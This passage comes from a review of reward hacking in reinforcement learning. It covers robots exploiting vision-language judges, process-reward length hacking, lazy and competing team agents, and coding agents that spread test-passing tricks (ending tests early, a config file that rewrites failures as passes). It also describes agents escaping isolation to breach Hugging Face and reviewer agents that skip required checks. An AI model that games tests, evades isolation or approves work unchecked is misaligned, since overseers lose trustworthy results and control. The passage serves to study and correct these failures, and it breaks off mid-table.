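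The judges were two small vision-language models, Ovis2 for the first four tasks below and Qwen3-VL for the other three. To measure their accuracy, Müller and Kudenko took 100 pictures per task and had the judge compare every pair in both orders, which gave 10,000 comparisons. A judge that always chose the same position would be right 49.5% of the time, since 100 of the comparisons pair a picture with itself.

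| Task | Correct labels | Second picture chosen | Result of paying the score directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59.4% | 81% | Worse policies |
| Open a window | 54.7% | 94% | Similar to VLM-PBRS |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | 93% | Could fall below the task reward alone |
| Open a door | 48.5% | 89% | Could fall below the task reward alone |
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | 40% | Similar to VLM-PBRS |
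| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | 41% | Worse policies |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | 56% | Worse policies |

Ovis2 was strongly biased towards whichever picture came second. Every pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the second picture about half the time. During training, the pictures come in random order, so many of the biased answers contradict each other and the Bradley–Terry formula brings the scores closer together. If every pair of window pictures had the average accuracy of 54.7%, the gap between the two scores would be only about 0.19. For the microwave, with an accuracy of 75.3%, the gap would be 1.1. The bias therefore mostly weakens the reward rather than pointing it in the wrong direction.

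Label accuracy was also a poor guide to which tasks the direct reward would harm. The direct reward worked for the window task, where the labels were barely better than chance, but led to worse policies for the burner task, where 70% of the labels were correct. A likely reason is that a consistent mistake about one kind of state gives the agent something to exploit, even if most labels are correct. Müller and Kudenko did not examine the individual mistakes, so their results don't establish this.

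Agents trained with VLM-PBRS learned faster than those trained on the task reward alone in five tasks, and slightly faster in the other two, where the labels were no better than chance. In the button task, VLM-PBRS even beat a hand-written reward that used the exact positions of the objects. But learning was slower and less reliable in the three kitchen tasks, so keeping the best policy intact did not ensure that every run would find it. Each method had only five training runs per task.

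Müller and Kudenko then replaced the judge in the door-opening task with a program that knew the true distances and gave wrong labels at a chosen rate, with 20 runs for each setting. When every label was wrong, the shaping reward encouraged the arm to stay away from its goal. The arm learned more slowly at first than it did with the task reward alone, but it still learned to open the door and eventually did better than without shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the wrong labels may have led it to explore more of the room. Learning was clearly faster only when at least 60% of the labels were correct.

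This is good evidence that a single agent can recover from a bad potential function. It is less reassuring for teams, because no partner was learning to rely on the arm's behaviour while it avoided the door. In Devlin and Kudenko's two-agent game, a misleading potential kept every pair of agents from the best outcome. The experiment with the arm also used wrong labels that reversed the entire scale. It did not test a false positive, which creates one attractive state in an otherwise sensible scale and might be harder for an agent to leave.

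### Rewards for steps of reasoning

The same problem arises when developers train a language model to reason. The task reward is sparse, with 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so developers often add a process reward model, which scores each line of the reasoning. A long wrong answer can then earn more than a short correct one. If each plausible line earns 1 point, a wrong answer with twelve plausible lines earns 12, while a correct answer with five earns 6, including the task reward.

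In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in an existing collection of about 84,000 responses to 5,750 questions. Each line was labelled 1 for good or −1 for poor. For each response, they added the line labels to the task reward, then checked whether the responses with the highest total for their question were correct.

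| Reward | Correct, highest total | Correct, lower total | Wrong, highest total | Wrong, lower total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| Delta, an earlier correction | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| Either new correction | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

Without correction, about three in ten of the top-scoring responses were wrong. Most correct responses also did not get the highest total for their question, though many may have scored below a longer correct response rather than a wrong one. In either case, training on such rewards would encourage longer responses.

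The simpler of the two new corrections subtracts the response's average line score from each line:

F′_t = F_t − F̄

If a response has ten good lines scored +1 and two poor ones scored −1, the average is 8/12, or about 0.67. Subtracting that average leaves each good line with 0.33 and each poor line with −1.67, so the twelve rewards add up to zero. The model still gets feedback on individual lines, but it can't raise its total by writing more of them. The other correction changes the line rewards only enough to keep wrong responses from scoring higher than correct ones.

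The zeros in the last row follow mathematically, because only the final answer can affect the total if the line rewards always add up to zero. Forbes and colleagues did not train a model in this analysis, so the table shows what the rewards would encourage, not what a model learned to do. The table also covers only one model at a time, and the simple correction cancels exactly only without discounting.

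For a team, a designer could apply the same correction by subtracting each agent's own average from its rewards. Every agent's shaping rewards would then add up to zero, and its best responses would stay the same. Subtracting an average taken over the whole team would not be enough, because one agent could still gain shaping reward while another lost it, even though the team's total would be zero.

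## How do agents score well by exploiting a judge's mistakes?

A judge's mistakes can shape the final policy when the designer gives agents the judge's score directly as reward, and sometimes even with potential-based shaping if training stops too early. A few false positives can be enough, because training steers agents towards whatever scores highly. The agent experiments in this section all trained one agent at a time, so they can't show how often teams learn to exploit a judge's mistakes.

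### How a rare mistake becomes the usual outcome

Suppose an agent can end an episode in any of 10,000 states, and only 10 of them complete the task. The judge gives all 10 a high score, but it also gives a high score to 1% of the other 9,990 states, or about 100. About 91% of the high-scoring states are therefore failures.

An untrained agent that stops in a random state reaches a false positive in about 1% of its episodes. Training makes high-scoring endings more likely. If all high-scoring endings are equally easy to reach, an agent that has learned to get a high score every time will end in a false positive in 91% of its episodes. The judge hasn't changed, but the agent now visits different states. The true figure could be higher, because states that only look like success are often easier to reach than real success.

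An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this. On a test set of 100 successes and 100 failures, the same judge would wrongly give a high score to about one failure, so about 100 of its 101 high scores would be correct. Among the 10,000 states, even a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would give high scores to about as many failures as successes.

### Which mistakes training makes more common

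The effect of a false positive also depends on how its score compares with the scores of other failures. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot arm to open a middle drawer when the drawer above it was already partly open. Before training, the arm succeeded in 17.2% of episodes and failed by opening the upper drawer in 14.1%. Training changed these rates by the following numbers of percentage points:

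| Source of reward | Successes | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, a model that scores robot videos | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer with redrawn videos | +14.1 | +1.9 |

With either judge, successes and wrong-drawer failures rose together, so a designer who watched only the success rate would have thought that training was going well. Robometer's overall accuracy was also misleading. It scored a random success above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Across all failures the figure was 85%, because most failures involved little progress of any kind and Robometer gave those low scores.

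Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. The best policy under this penalty gives each outcome a probability proportional to

old probability × e^(score/β)

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. Suppose successes score 0.8, wrong-drawer failures 0.7 and other failures 0.1. With β = 0.5, successes rise from 17% to 38% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 25%, both at the expense of other failures. With β = 0.05, successes reach 90% and wrong-drawer failures fall back to 10%. But if the two had equal scores, the ratio between them would never change, however weak the penalty.

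A false positive can therefore become more common as long as it scores higher than the outcomes it replaces, even if it doesn't score higher than success. Using only episodes from before training, Luo and colleagues applied this rule to predict which of three cube arrangements in a stacking task would lead to exploitation. In the arrangement they predicted, training with Robometer raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. The rate did not rise in the other two.

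On a physical arm, the drawer policies opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training on actual completion.

For the last row of the table, a program redrew each video with every object the instruction didn't mention in its starting position, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. This fix needs no labels, but it does need a program that can redraw the scene.

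### What kinds of failure get high scores?

In the wrong drawer example, the agent's behaviour resembles the task without completing it. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill", which share most of their words but have very different results. Position can also mislead a judge. Lee and colleagues report that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot holding the toy monkey above the towel. In the switch room, the equivalent is two agents standing next to their switches.

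A judge may also give a high score for completing part of a task. If the instruction is to pick up a tool and then fix a machine, the score may be high once the agent has the tool. In the switch room, a single agent on its switch might be enough for a high score.

Other mistakes come from ignoring the order of steps. Huang and colleagues point out that when the instruction is to turn off a machine and then repair it, a similarity score may be high even if the repair came first. Ignoring timing can cause similar mistakes. If a door opens only when two agents are at their switches at the same time, a judge may reward them for visiting one after the other, even though the door stays shut.

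Finally, a score can depend on the camera's position or the wording of the prompt. From a low angle, an agent in front of its switch could appear to be standing on it. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that even GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro perform poorly when the camera misses part of the scene or the scene is unfamiliar. Robots trained on such models' scores learned to get high scores without completing the task. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to open phone apps, with CLIP as the judge. Prompts that described the goal, such as "Screenshot of Gmail on Android", worked better than commands such as "Open Gmail", probably because CLIP learned from captions.

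Huang and colleagues tested for several of these mistakes. They took recordings that matched their instructions and altered each pair by playing the recording backwards, adding "do not" to the instruction, swapping two steps or removing one. Their CLIP-based judges still gave many of the altered pairs high scores, even though the judges had been trained on similar pairs as examples of mismatches.

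### Are false positives worse than missed successes?

Huang and colleagues also trained agents in three games: the platform game Montezuma's Revenge, the survival game Crafter, and a grid world where the agent has to touch objects in a given order. Adding rewards from either of two CLIP-based judges to the task reward lowered scores in all three. The drop was tiny in Montezuma's Revenge, but in the grid world the score fell from 24.9 to 19.4 with one judge and to 12.4 with the other. Agents in Montezuma's Revenge collected rewards for falling off cliffs.

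In Crafter, 98% of the successes that these judges reported on test recordings were real, yet the agents still did badly. Huang and colleagues attribute this to false positives in situations that the recordings didn't cover. That fits the base-rate argument, but they also say that their fixed list of instructions held the agent back, because it didn't cover events such as a zombie attack.

A more controlled experiment used simulated judges that read the agent's exact position in the game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to get through three rooms, and it also received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations.

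| Judge | Agents reaching the goal | Area under the learning curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.550 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0.608 |
| Small rewards for getting close to each target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Rewards for later steps even if earlier ones are missing | 16.7% | 0.051 |

The agent trained with the judge that ignored the order of the steps kept walking to the exit without the key. Completing every step would still have earned the highest total reward, but the agent rarely learned to do so in the available training time.

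Huang and colleagues conclude that false positives do more harm than false negatives, which are successes that the judge misses. They treat having no judge as the extreme case of false negatives, and agents without a judge did better than agents with either flawed judge. In another test, adding small false rewards to a given percentage of the map did more damage than removing the same percentage of the correct rewards.

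However, a map contains far more ordinary locations than targets, so equal error rates produce many more false positives than false negatives. The test shows that a given false-positive rate can do more harm than the same false-negative rate, but not that one false positive is worse than one missed success. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks may exaggerate the harm from false positives because they are long and have very rare rewards, and that rewarding partial success sometimes helps agents explore.

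Studies of language models trained with automatic answer checkers give a more mixed picture. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a simple model in which errors shrink the learning signal to

1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

of its original size. With rates of 20% and 10%, the signal shrinks to 70%, whichever rate belongs to which kind of error. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) likewise cautions that its results do not establish that false positives are intrinsically more harmful.

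In that simple model, every wrong answer has the same chance of passing, so a language model gains nothing by preferring one wrong answer to another. Systematic errors let some wrong answers pass more often than others, so the language model can gain by preferring those. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Egashira et al., 2026) found in arithmetic experiments that the damage depended on the pattern of errors rather than their overall rate. Systematic false positives could make training collapse, while random ones did not.

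A pretrained judge usually gives similar scores to similar pictures, so its false positives tend to be systematic. Systematic errors would fit Müller and Kudenko's result for the burner task.

### Making judges stricter

Huang and colleagues' correction, BiMI, replaces a continuous similarity reward with a single payment. The agent receives it when the similarity score passes a threshold, which they set so that about 90% of known correct examples pass. BiMI then subtracts the proportion of time steps at which the judge reported that instruction as complete in the previous round of training:

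reward = max(pass − frequency, 0)

where pass is 1 if the score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. If the judge had reported "climb the ladder" as complete at 40% of steps, the payment would be 0.6. The idea is that a judge that reports success all the time is probably wrong.

BiMI raised the grid-world score from 12.4 to 37.5 for agents rewarded by the weaker judge, and from 19.4 to 33.6 for agents rewarded by the other judge. In Montezuma's Revenge, scores rose by 14% and 4%. In Crafter, they fell by 15% and 12%, because agents there have to repeat some steps, such as drinking water, and BiMI gives smaller rewards for frequent events.

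An exploration bonus without any judge is a harder baseline to beat. Adding BiMI to the bonus clearly helped in Montezuma's Revenge, where the score rose from 0.174 to at least 0.267, but it made little difference in the grid world and led to lower scores in Crafter. BiMI made the judges less harmful, but only the Montezuma's Revenge result is good evidence that adding a corrected judge is better than using the bonus alone.

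Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, fix the judge's instructions instead. They first trained a simulated robot arm on an assembly task, using only rewards from a vision-language model acting as the judge. The predicted reward rose during training, but true success stayed at zero. The judge often reported success before the robot had finished, for example when it had only picked up the part.

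Their method, Demo2Reward, uses a few successful demonstrations, usually three in simulation. It cuts each into clips that start at the beginning and end at successive time steps, with a label for whether the task is complete by then. A second vision-language model receives examples of the judge's mistakes and suggests a new instruction. The program keeps the suggestion if it increases

share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted

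On clips of a robot moving a can, the judge accepted every success under the original instruction, but also 26.1% of the failures. With the new instruction, it accepted no failures but only 68.8% of the successes. The formula's value rose from 0.749 to 1.007. An instruction that made the judge reject everything would score 1, almost as high, so Gumbsch and colleagues repeat the search from several starting points.

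The new instructions also led to better policies. Success rates rose by up to 40% in simulation. A physical arm learning to put a lid on a pot had a 20% higher success rate after about 100 episodes. It did about as well as it did with correct rewards.

The false-positive rate of zero comes from the same clips Gumbsch and colleagues used to choose the instruction, so it may be higher in new situations. All the failures in those clips are unfinished parts of successful demonstrations. Choosing an instruction with these clips helps make the judge wait until the robot has finished, but the clips include few of the strange failures an agent might discover during training.

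Schroeder and colleagues train their judge on a wider range of failures. They add random actions to simulated demonstrations and play parts of real videos backwards, so the judge also learns to recognise lost progress. Robots trained only on this judge's scores succeeded at 24 of 40 tasks, compared with fewer than 10 for robots trained on the other judges' scores.

A simpler safeguard is to require more confidence from the judge. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model to choose which computer-generated videos of robot behaviour a policy should imitate. They checked 40 of its verdicts by hand. When asked directly whether the robot had succeeded, the model accepted 8 of the 18 failures, so about a third of the videos it accepted were failures. They then accepted a video only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, and report that this substantially reduced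 false positives.

A stricter threshold also tends to reject more real successes. Guo and colleagues can accept this because they generate 500 videos per task in each round and only need the good ones. Missing rewards would be a much bigger problem for an agent that rarely succeeds. Their judge also leaves less room for exploitation because it filters examples instead of rewarding the robot at every step.

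A threshold only helps if the judge scores failures lower than successes. Robometer's published training method ends an episode once its estimated probability of success passes 0.6. When Luo and colleagues applied this test to recordings of the drawer task, 89% of the wrong-drawer failures passed, compared with 73% of the successes. A higher threshold would probably not have fixed this.

### Why did an earlier study see no reward hacking?

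Baumli and colleagues used only rewards from CLIP to train agents to find, lift and move objects in a simulated house and to open apps on a simulated phone. The true reward rose along with CLIP's reward, and the researchers saw no reward hacking "within the training budget". They attribute a consistent gap between the two rewards to CLIP's mistakes.

One likely reason for the good result is that their judge compared each picture with several goals. A softmax function turned the similarities into probabilities, and the agent received a reward only if the probability of its own goal passed a threshold. Suppose the similarity to "lift the cup" is 0.30 and the similarity to "lift the plate" is 0.28. With only these two goals and a temperature of 0.01, which makes the function sensitive to small differences, the probability of the cup goal is 0.88. If both similarities were 0.30, it would be 0.5.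 The comparison can prevent a reward for lifting the wrong object, as long as another goal names that object.

The episode also ended at the first reward, so an agent could collect only one false reward per episode, but it could still do so in every episode. Gumbsch and colleagues also gave at most one reward per episode in their main experiments, and their unrepaired judge still led to poor policies. Ending the episode is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

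Success was probably also easier to reach by chance, at least for tasks like finding an object. If 1,000 of the 10,000 end states in the earlier example were successes, only about 8% of the high-scoring states would be failures at the same 1% false-positive rate. Each agent also learned many goals at once, so a shortcut that worked for only one of them would have added little to its total reward.

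Larger versions of CLIP gave more accurate rewards and led to better agents, and Baumli and colleagues expected better vision-language models to help further. But size alone has not solved the problem, since Schroeder and colleagues found exploitation with much larger and newer models.

The studies also differ in what they count as reward hacking. Baumli and colleagues looked for cases where the true reward fell while the judge's reward kept rising. The drawer experiment would not have counted as reward hacking by that test, because successes became more common along with the wrong-drawer failures. Such failures could explain some of the gap between the two rewards in Baumli and colleagues' results, but they did not break the gap down by type of failure.

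## What can go wrong only when there is more than one agent?

In a team, an agent can also gain reward by collecting it for its partners' work or by competing with them for it. Papers on language-model rewards often warn about this, but few researchers have measured it. A non-exhaustive literature search found no experiment in which a team trained from scratch learned to exploit a pretrained judge. The evidence on such teams comes from tasks with other kinds of reward. Studies of language-model teams offer more direct evidence of exploitation, but in those studies, too, a program computed the score.

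### Idle agents

In Lin and colleagues' Two-Switch task, the usual team reward gives each agent 1 point whenever either one triggers a switch. If the orange agent learns this first, it can trigger both switches itself, and the green agent collects 2 points for doing nothing.

Under a shared task reward, the green agent would do slightly better by helping than by staying idle, because rewards would arrive sooner, but it has little reason to change. Suppose the orange agent would reach the second switch at step 20, while the green agent could trigger it at step 12. With γ = 0.99, the second point is worth 0.82 at step 20 and 0.89 at step 12, so helping adds only 0.07 to the green agent's return. While the green agent is still learning to help, it may also get in its partner's way and lose more than it gains.

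A judge can remove even this small reason. Suppose the designer rewards the team once, at the end of a fixed-length episode, for how well the final picture matches "both switches are on". The picture is the same whoever triggered the switches, so the green agent gains nothing by helping. If the designer wanted the agents to share the work, a high score is a false positive when one agent triggered both switches.

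Lin and colleagues describe the idle agent as a risk of team rewards, but they did not count how often it appeared. Liu, Pu and colleagues had already studied the problem experimentally in *Lazy Agents* (2023) and found that idle agents harm both exploration and exploitation (here, using what the agents have already learned). They define a fully lazy agent, roughly, as one whose actions have no causal effect on the world outside the team. They built a training method around this idea, without a judge, and report that it outperformed earlier methods on sparse-reward versions of the StarCraft and football tasks. *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* (2023) describes a similar approach, also without a judge, which penalises agents whose observations have no causal link to the team reward.

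In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied two language models that solve maths problems together. One plans and monitors progress, and the other carries out the steps. After training with rewards for correct answers, one agent tended to dominate. The agent that was supposed to carry out the steps often output blanks instead, and its steps had much less influence on the reasoning that followed than its partner's did. Accuracy on a set of 500 problems fell from 75.0% to 74.4% during training, but that is only three problems, so the imbalance is better evidence of a problem than the drop in accuracy. Changing the prompts reduced the problem but did not remove it.

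Something similar may have happened in Ma and colleagues' football experiments, where one player dribbled towards goal while the others wandered off to the sideline or a corner. All eleven received the same reward for a goal. However, these teams had no judge and learned from the game's own goal reward, in one case with the expected-threat potential added, and the goals they scored were real. The researchers noticed the pattern when they watched the trained teams and did not count how often it occurred. Still, a designer who sees players wandering in a team trained with a judge can't assume that the judge caused it, since it also happened without one.

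### Hoarding the rewarded jobs

Rewarding agents individually gives idle ones a reason to work, but it can also make them compete for whichever jobs are rewarded. Suppose two cooks in Overcooked each receive 20 points for every soup the team delivers, plus 5 points for every onion they personally put in the pot. If one cook handles the onions and the other the dishes, they deliver one soup per round. The onion cook adds three onions and earns 20 + 3 × 5 = 35 points, while the dish cook earns 20.

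Suppose the dish cook goes for the onions too, and the dishes arrive late. The pair deliver only 0.8 soups per round, which gives each cook 16 points. Each also places an average of 1.2 onions per round, for another 6 points. The dish cook now earns 22 points instead of 20, even though the team delivers a fifth fewer soups. Neither cook gains by switching to the dishes while the other stays on onions, so the competition is a Nash equilibrium. With a bonus of 3 points per onion, the dish cook would earn only 19.6 points by competing and should stay with the dishes.

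In their introduction, Urgun and Gungor warn that agents may hoard resources or concentrate on rewarded subtasks, and that rewards written by a language model may encourage them to compete, but they do not measure these risks. Their results suggest that hoarding could easily be confused with ordinary failure. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, the team trained on the task reward alone had no bonus to hoard but still coordinated badly, averaging 11.3 invalid deliveries per episode, compared with 0.85 for the team with the best reward program.

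*Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) is the one clear report of a rewarded subtask replacing the real task in a team, although people wrote the reward, not a pretrained model. The agents played a team sport on roller skates. A team received 2 points of reward for each point it scored in a match, and less for carrying the ball past checkpoints. When the developers added a reward for passing, the agents quickly stopped scoring and collected that reward instead. A single agent could not have learned this, because passing requires a teammate.

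The same thing happened when the developers rewarded the ball carrier for skating on the wall. That reward was at most 0.003, so an agent had to collect it at least 667 times to match the reward for one point in the game. The agents pursued it anyway, which the developers attribute to its being more immediate. In both cases the agents pursued a subtask instead of the game, but there is no sign that teammates were competing over the subtask.

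The developers also used larger batches of experience to prevent what they call superstition, in which an agent learns from rewards that its own actions did not cause. For example, a player might keep skating in circles because a teammate once scored while it was doing so.

### Posing in a formation

A team might also learn to earn high scores from the judge model without playing well. Suppose CLIP scores ordinary football at 0.25 and three neat lines of players at 0.30, and the designer adds the raw score to the reward with a weight of 0.5. With Ma and colleagues' discount factor of 0.995, holding the lines for a whole match adds 0.5 × 0.05 / 0.005 = 5 to each player's return, as much as five immediate goals.

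A single robot can also pose, for instance by holding an object above its target, but it can stop posing on its own. In a formation, a player who leaves the line to run into space lowers the whole team's score, and the run helps only if a teammate has already learned to pass there. Each player may therefore do best to stay in line as long as the others do. The potential-based reward shaping that Ma and colleagues used removes the lasting gain from posing, though it can still affect which habits a team learns.

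Nobody seems to have measured posing in a trained team. The closest evidence is that Ma and colleagues' teams played in different styles when given different fixed instructions. But the team told to attack also shot accurately, which a team that only looked aggressive would not do.

Ma and colleagues also illustrate one attack by a team trained with changing instructions. The goalkeeper plays a long ball to the right back, who finds a midfielder running into space in the centre. A short pass and a dribble then lead to a goal, while another player stays back in case of a counterattack. The players' positions clearly served a purpose here, but the researchers chose the example, and one attack can't show how often the team played like this.

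### Scores that make teammates rivals

Even a judge that makes no mistakes can reward an agent for obstructing its teammate. Suppose the judge divides one unit of credit between two cooks according to how much each contributed. If they work together, they deliver four soups and get half the credit each. If cook A keeps the onions out of cook B's reach, they deliver two soups and A gets all the credit. Each cook's reward is 1 point for every soup the team delivers, plus w times its share of the credit. A gets 4 + 0.5w by cooperating and 2 + w by obstructing B, so obstructing is better for A whenever w is above 4.

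The judge is right about who contributed more in both cases, but the amount of credit is fixed, so one cook can gain only if the other loses. LCA avoids this by judging each agent's move separately, so both can gain at once.

The review *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams* (2022) states that individual shaping rewards speed up learning but can lead to selfish behaviour. One of its examples is a traffic light rewarded only for keeping the queue at its own junction short. The review describes this trade-off as known and does not measure it. Among rewards written by a language model, the nearest case is in one of Urgun's battles, where each marine was penalised for its own death, but he did not test the penalty's effect separately.

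Individual rewards can also help. *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022) describes experiments in which each agent's reward combined its own interests with those of its subgroup and the whole population. Some populations of partly selfish agents earned over 30% more than populations whose agents shared all their rewards. A designer therefore can't avoid trouble simply by removing individual rewards. In the example with the cooks, whether individual credit does any harm depends on the weight.

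### Why is there no direct evidence from a judge?

V-GEPF and LCA both trained teams with a pretrained judge, but neither study looked for proxy exploitation. Both report better results than their baselines, but this doesn't rule out exploitation, because success and exploitation can increase together, as they did in the drawer experiment. The base-rate argument also applies to teams, so the lack of examples is probably due to a lack of experiments rather than teams being resistant to exploitation.

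*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of research on teams of language models, lists two related risks as open problems. One is that a judge from the same model family as the agents may drift with them until its score carries no useful information. The only remedy the survey found is to use judges from different families, and it calls this remedy brittle. The other risk is that frequent scores for individual steps may outweigh a rare reward for the team's result. The survey also estimates that running a team of language models during training costs 10 to 100 times as much as running a single agent, which may help explain why so few people have tested these risks.

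### Tricks that spread between coding agents

Language models can read each other's work, so one agent's way of beating a score can spread to the others without further training. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI was running an internal cybersecurity evaluation with agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents used a software package repository as a message board and together broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu et al., 2026) cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that the agents were trying to make the evaluation's scorer pass tasks that could not be solved. OpenAI said one of the causes was that agents adopted goals from one another.

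*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of spread in a controlled setting. The agents write programs that pass or fail automatic tests. Some programs can pass without solving the problem by using tricks, such as ending the test process with a success signal before it records any failures, or adding a settings file that changes failures into passes in the test report. Hu and colleagues counted a program as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter check that ran the solution separately.

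They created two source agents from small open models. Each model first learned from artificial documents about the testing software, then went through 500 steps of reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. The agent based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly used the settings file, and the one based on Gemma-3-12B mostly ended the tests early. Other models, which had not gone through this training, then received passing programs by one of these agents as examples and wrote programs for different problems. With ten examples, these shares of their programs were hacks:

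| Model receiving the examples | Examples mostly with the settings file | Examples mostly ending the tests early |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that the settings file spread more easily because it looks like an ordinary part of a test setup that a programmer might reuse. A low rate can mean that a model declines to use the trick or doesn't understand it. Low rates also depended on the situation. After seeing the settings-file examples, GPT-5.5 produced a hack in about 25% of the cases where it had failed a problem and received the error report. Llama 3.3 70B ignored hacks in code, but when the Qwen-based agent wrote it a plan in plain language, it produced a hack on 16% of problems at the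 first attempt. Llama produced none when the planner had not learned the tricks.

The tricks also spread through shared memory. In each round of this experiment, a source agent and another model solved the same problem independently, then stored their programs and test results where the other model could consult them later. Qwen3-235B and Claude Opus 4.7 picked up the tricks most often.

#### When does a trick keep spreading?

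Hu and colleagues also removed the source agent after the first step and let each new agent learn from the programs of the one before. They derive a simple condition for whether a rare trick spreads or dies out. Suppose a small fraction x of the passing programs are hacks and each agent sees k of them. Its chance of seeing one hack is then about kx. If it copies that hack with probability θ, and would otherwise solve a problem properly with probability u, the fraction of hacks among the next agent's passing programs is about

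kθx / u

The trick spreads if kθ/u is above 1. Suppose each agent gets five examples (k = 5) and has a 6% chance of copying a single hack (θ = 0.06). If the agents can solve half of the problems properly (u = 0.5), kθ/u is 0.6 and the trick dies out. If they can solve only a fifth, kθ/u is 1.5 and the trick spreads, because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute it.

This fits the results on problems that a model could solve at most half the time. Hacks persisted in several chains and became more common in chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents that began with programs from the Gemma-based source. The programs in those chains also gained more comments justifying the hack, and the comments became more persuasive. When Hu and colleagues put programs from the sixth step of such a chain into shared memory, those programs led to more hacking than the original source's programs had.

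#### Who gets the work?

An agent's hacks can also change how a team divides its work. Hu and colleagues had another language model, the orchestrator, choose one of four coding agents for each problem. The orchestrator was supposed to get correct solutions at low cost, and it could see each agent's earlier programs and test results. One version included a source agent among the four. The other replaced it with the same model without the special training, listed under the same name, size and cost.

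Several orchestrators did not use the source agent's tricks themselves but still chose it more often than its honest counterpart, because passing the tests made its record look better. In a team that shares its code, giving such an agent more work would also expose the other agents to more hacks.

In another test, one model wrote a final program after seeing attempts by a source agent and three honest agents. Hacks often remained in the final program when only the source agent's attempt had passed the tests, but almost never when an honest attempt had passed too.

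The experiments show that tricks can spread, but not how often they would in ordinary use. The source agents had both studied documents about the testing software and been trained with reinforcement learning, and agents with only one of the two caused almost no copying. The models that copied them did not learn from a reward but imitated what they read, which the football and cooking agents cannot do.

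Hu and colleagues found that asking an agent to review its own program reduced hacking in every model they tried, though most models still produced some hacks. A separate reviewer blocked most hacks but also rejected some legitimate solutions. Most reviewers let more hacks through when they could see that a program had passed the tests.

### Approving a peer's work without checking it

Reviewers can also learn bad habits. Luo and colleagues studied this with a game by Shi, Zhang and Yang, in which two language-model agents play ten episodes. In each episode, both agents solve their own task, exchange messages, and then accept or reject each other's work. The rule is to accept only after receiving the complete log of what the other agent did. But a log usually has 3,000 to 17,000 characters, and in the main version of the game the messages have room for only about 1,000, so an agent that follows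 the rule has to reject every time.

The game's feedback instead favors breaking the rule by accepting work without the log. An agent earns 10 points if its verdict matches whether the work was correct. If the peer is correct with probability p, accepting without the log earns 10p points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p), so accepting is better whenever p is above one half. The agents here were correct about 87% of the time, so accepting earned about 8.7 points on average and following the rule earned about 1.3.

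A program, not a pretrained judge, scores each verdict by comparing it with the truth. The points are accurate, but a correct guess gets as many as a careful check. Under this scoring, no agent accepted without the log in the first episode, but all had done so by the sixth. Many had first written themselves a note relaxing the rule, after repeated feedback that their rejections were wrong.

#### Why a penalty is not enough

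A designer could add a penalty for accepting bad work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 and an incorrect one −1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting work that turns out to be wrong. Accepting without the log is still better if

p > (2 + λ) / (4 + λ)

The penalty has to be above 11.4 at p = 0.87, 36 at p = 0.95, and 196 at p = 0.99 to make rejection the better choice. The required penalty grows as the peer becomes more reliable, and the designer would need to know p to set it.

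Luo and colleagues' method, PROVE, makes the training reward depend on whether the log arrived:

| Situation | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log arrived, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Log arrived, work incorrect | −1 | +1 |
| Log did not arrive | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is better by 1 point for any value of p. But a correct verdict with the log earns more than a rejection without evidence, so an agent that could have obtained the log doesn't get the highest reward by rejecting everything.

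The method also rewards each part of an agent's work separately. A message receives the average reward of the two verdicts it can affect, and a private note receives the reward of that agent's next verdict. The steps an agent takes on its own task earn 1 if its answer is correct and −1 if it isn't. After four rounds of training without this last reward, the agents solved 80.8% of their own tasks, compared with 86.7% for agents trained with it.

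#### Results and limits

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 games of six episodes each. The agents still saw the original, misleading feedback during training, but only the new reward was used to update the model. They then tested the model on ten new task sequences of ten episodes each. The first two rows cover only games in which the log could not fit into the messages, while the other rows also include games in which it could.

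| Measure | Before training | After training |
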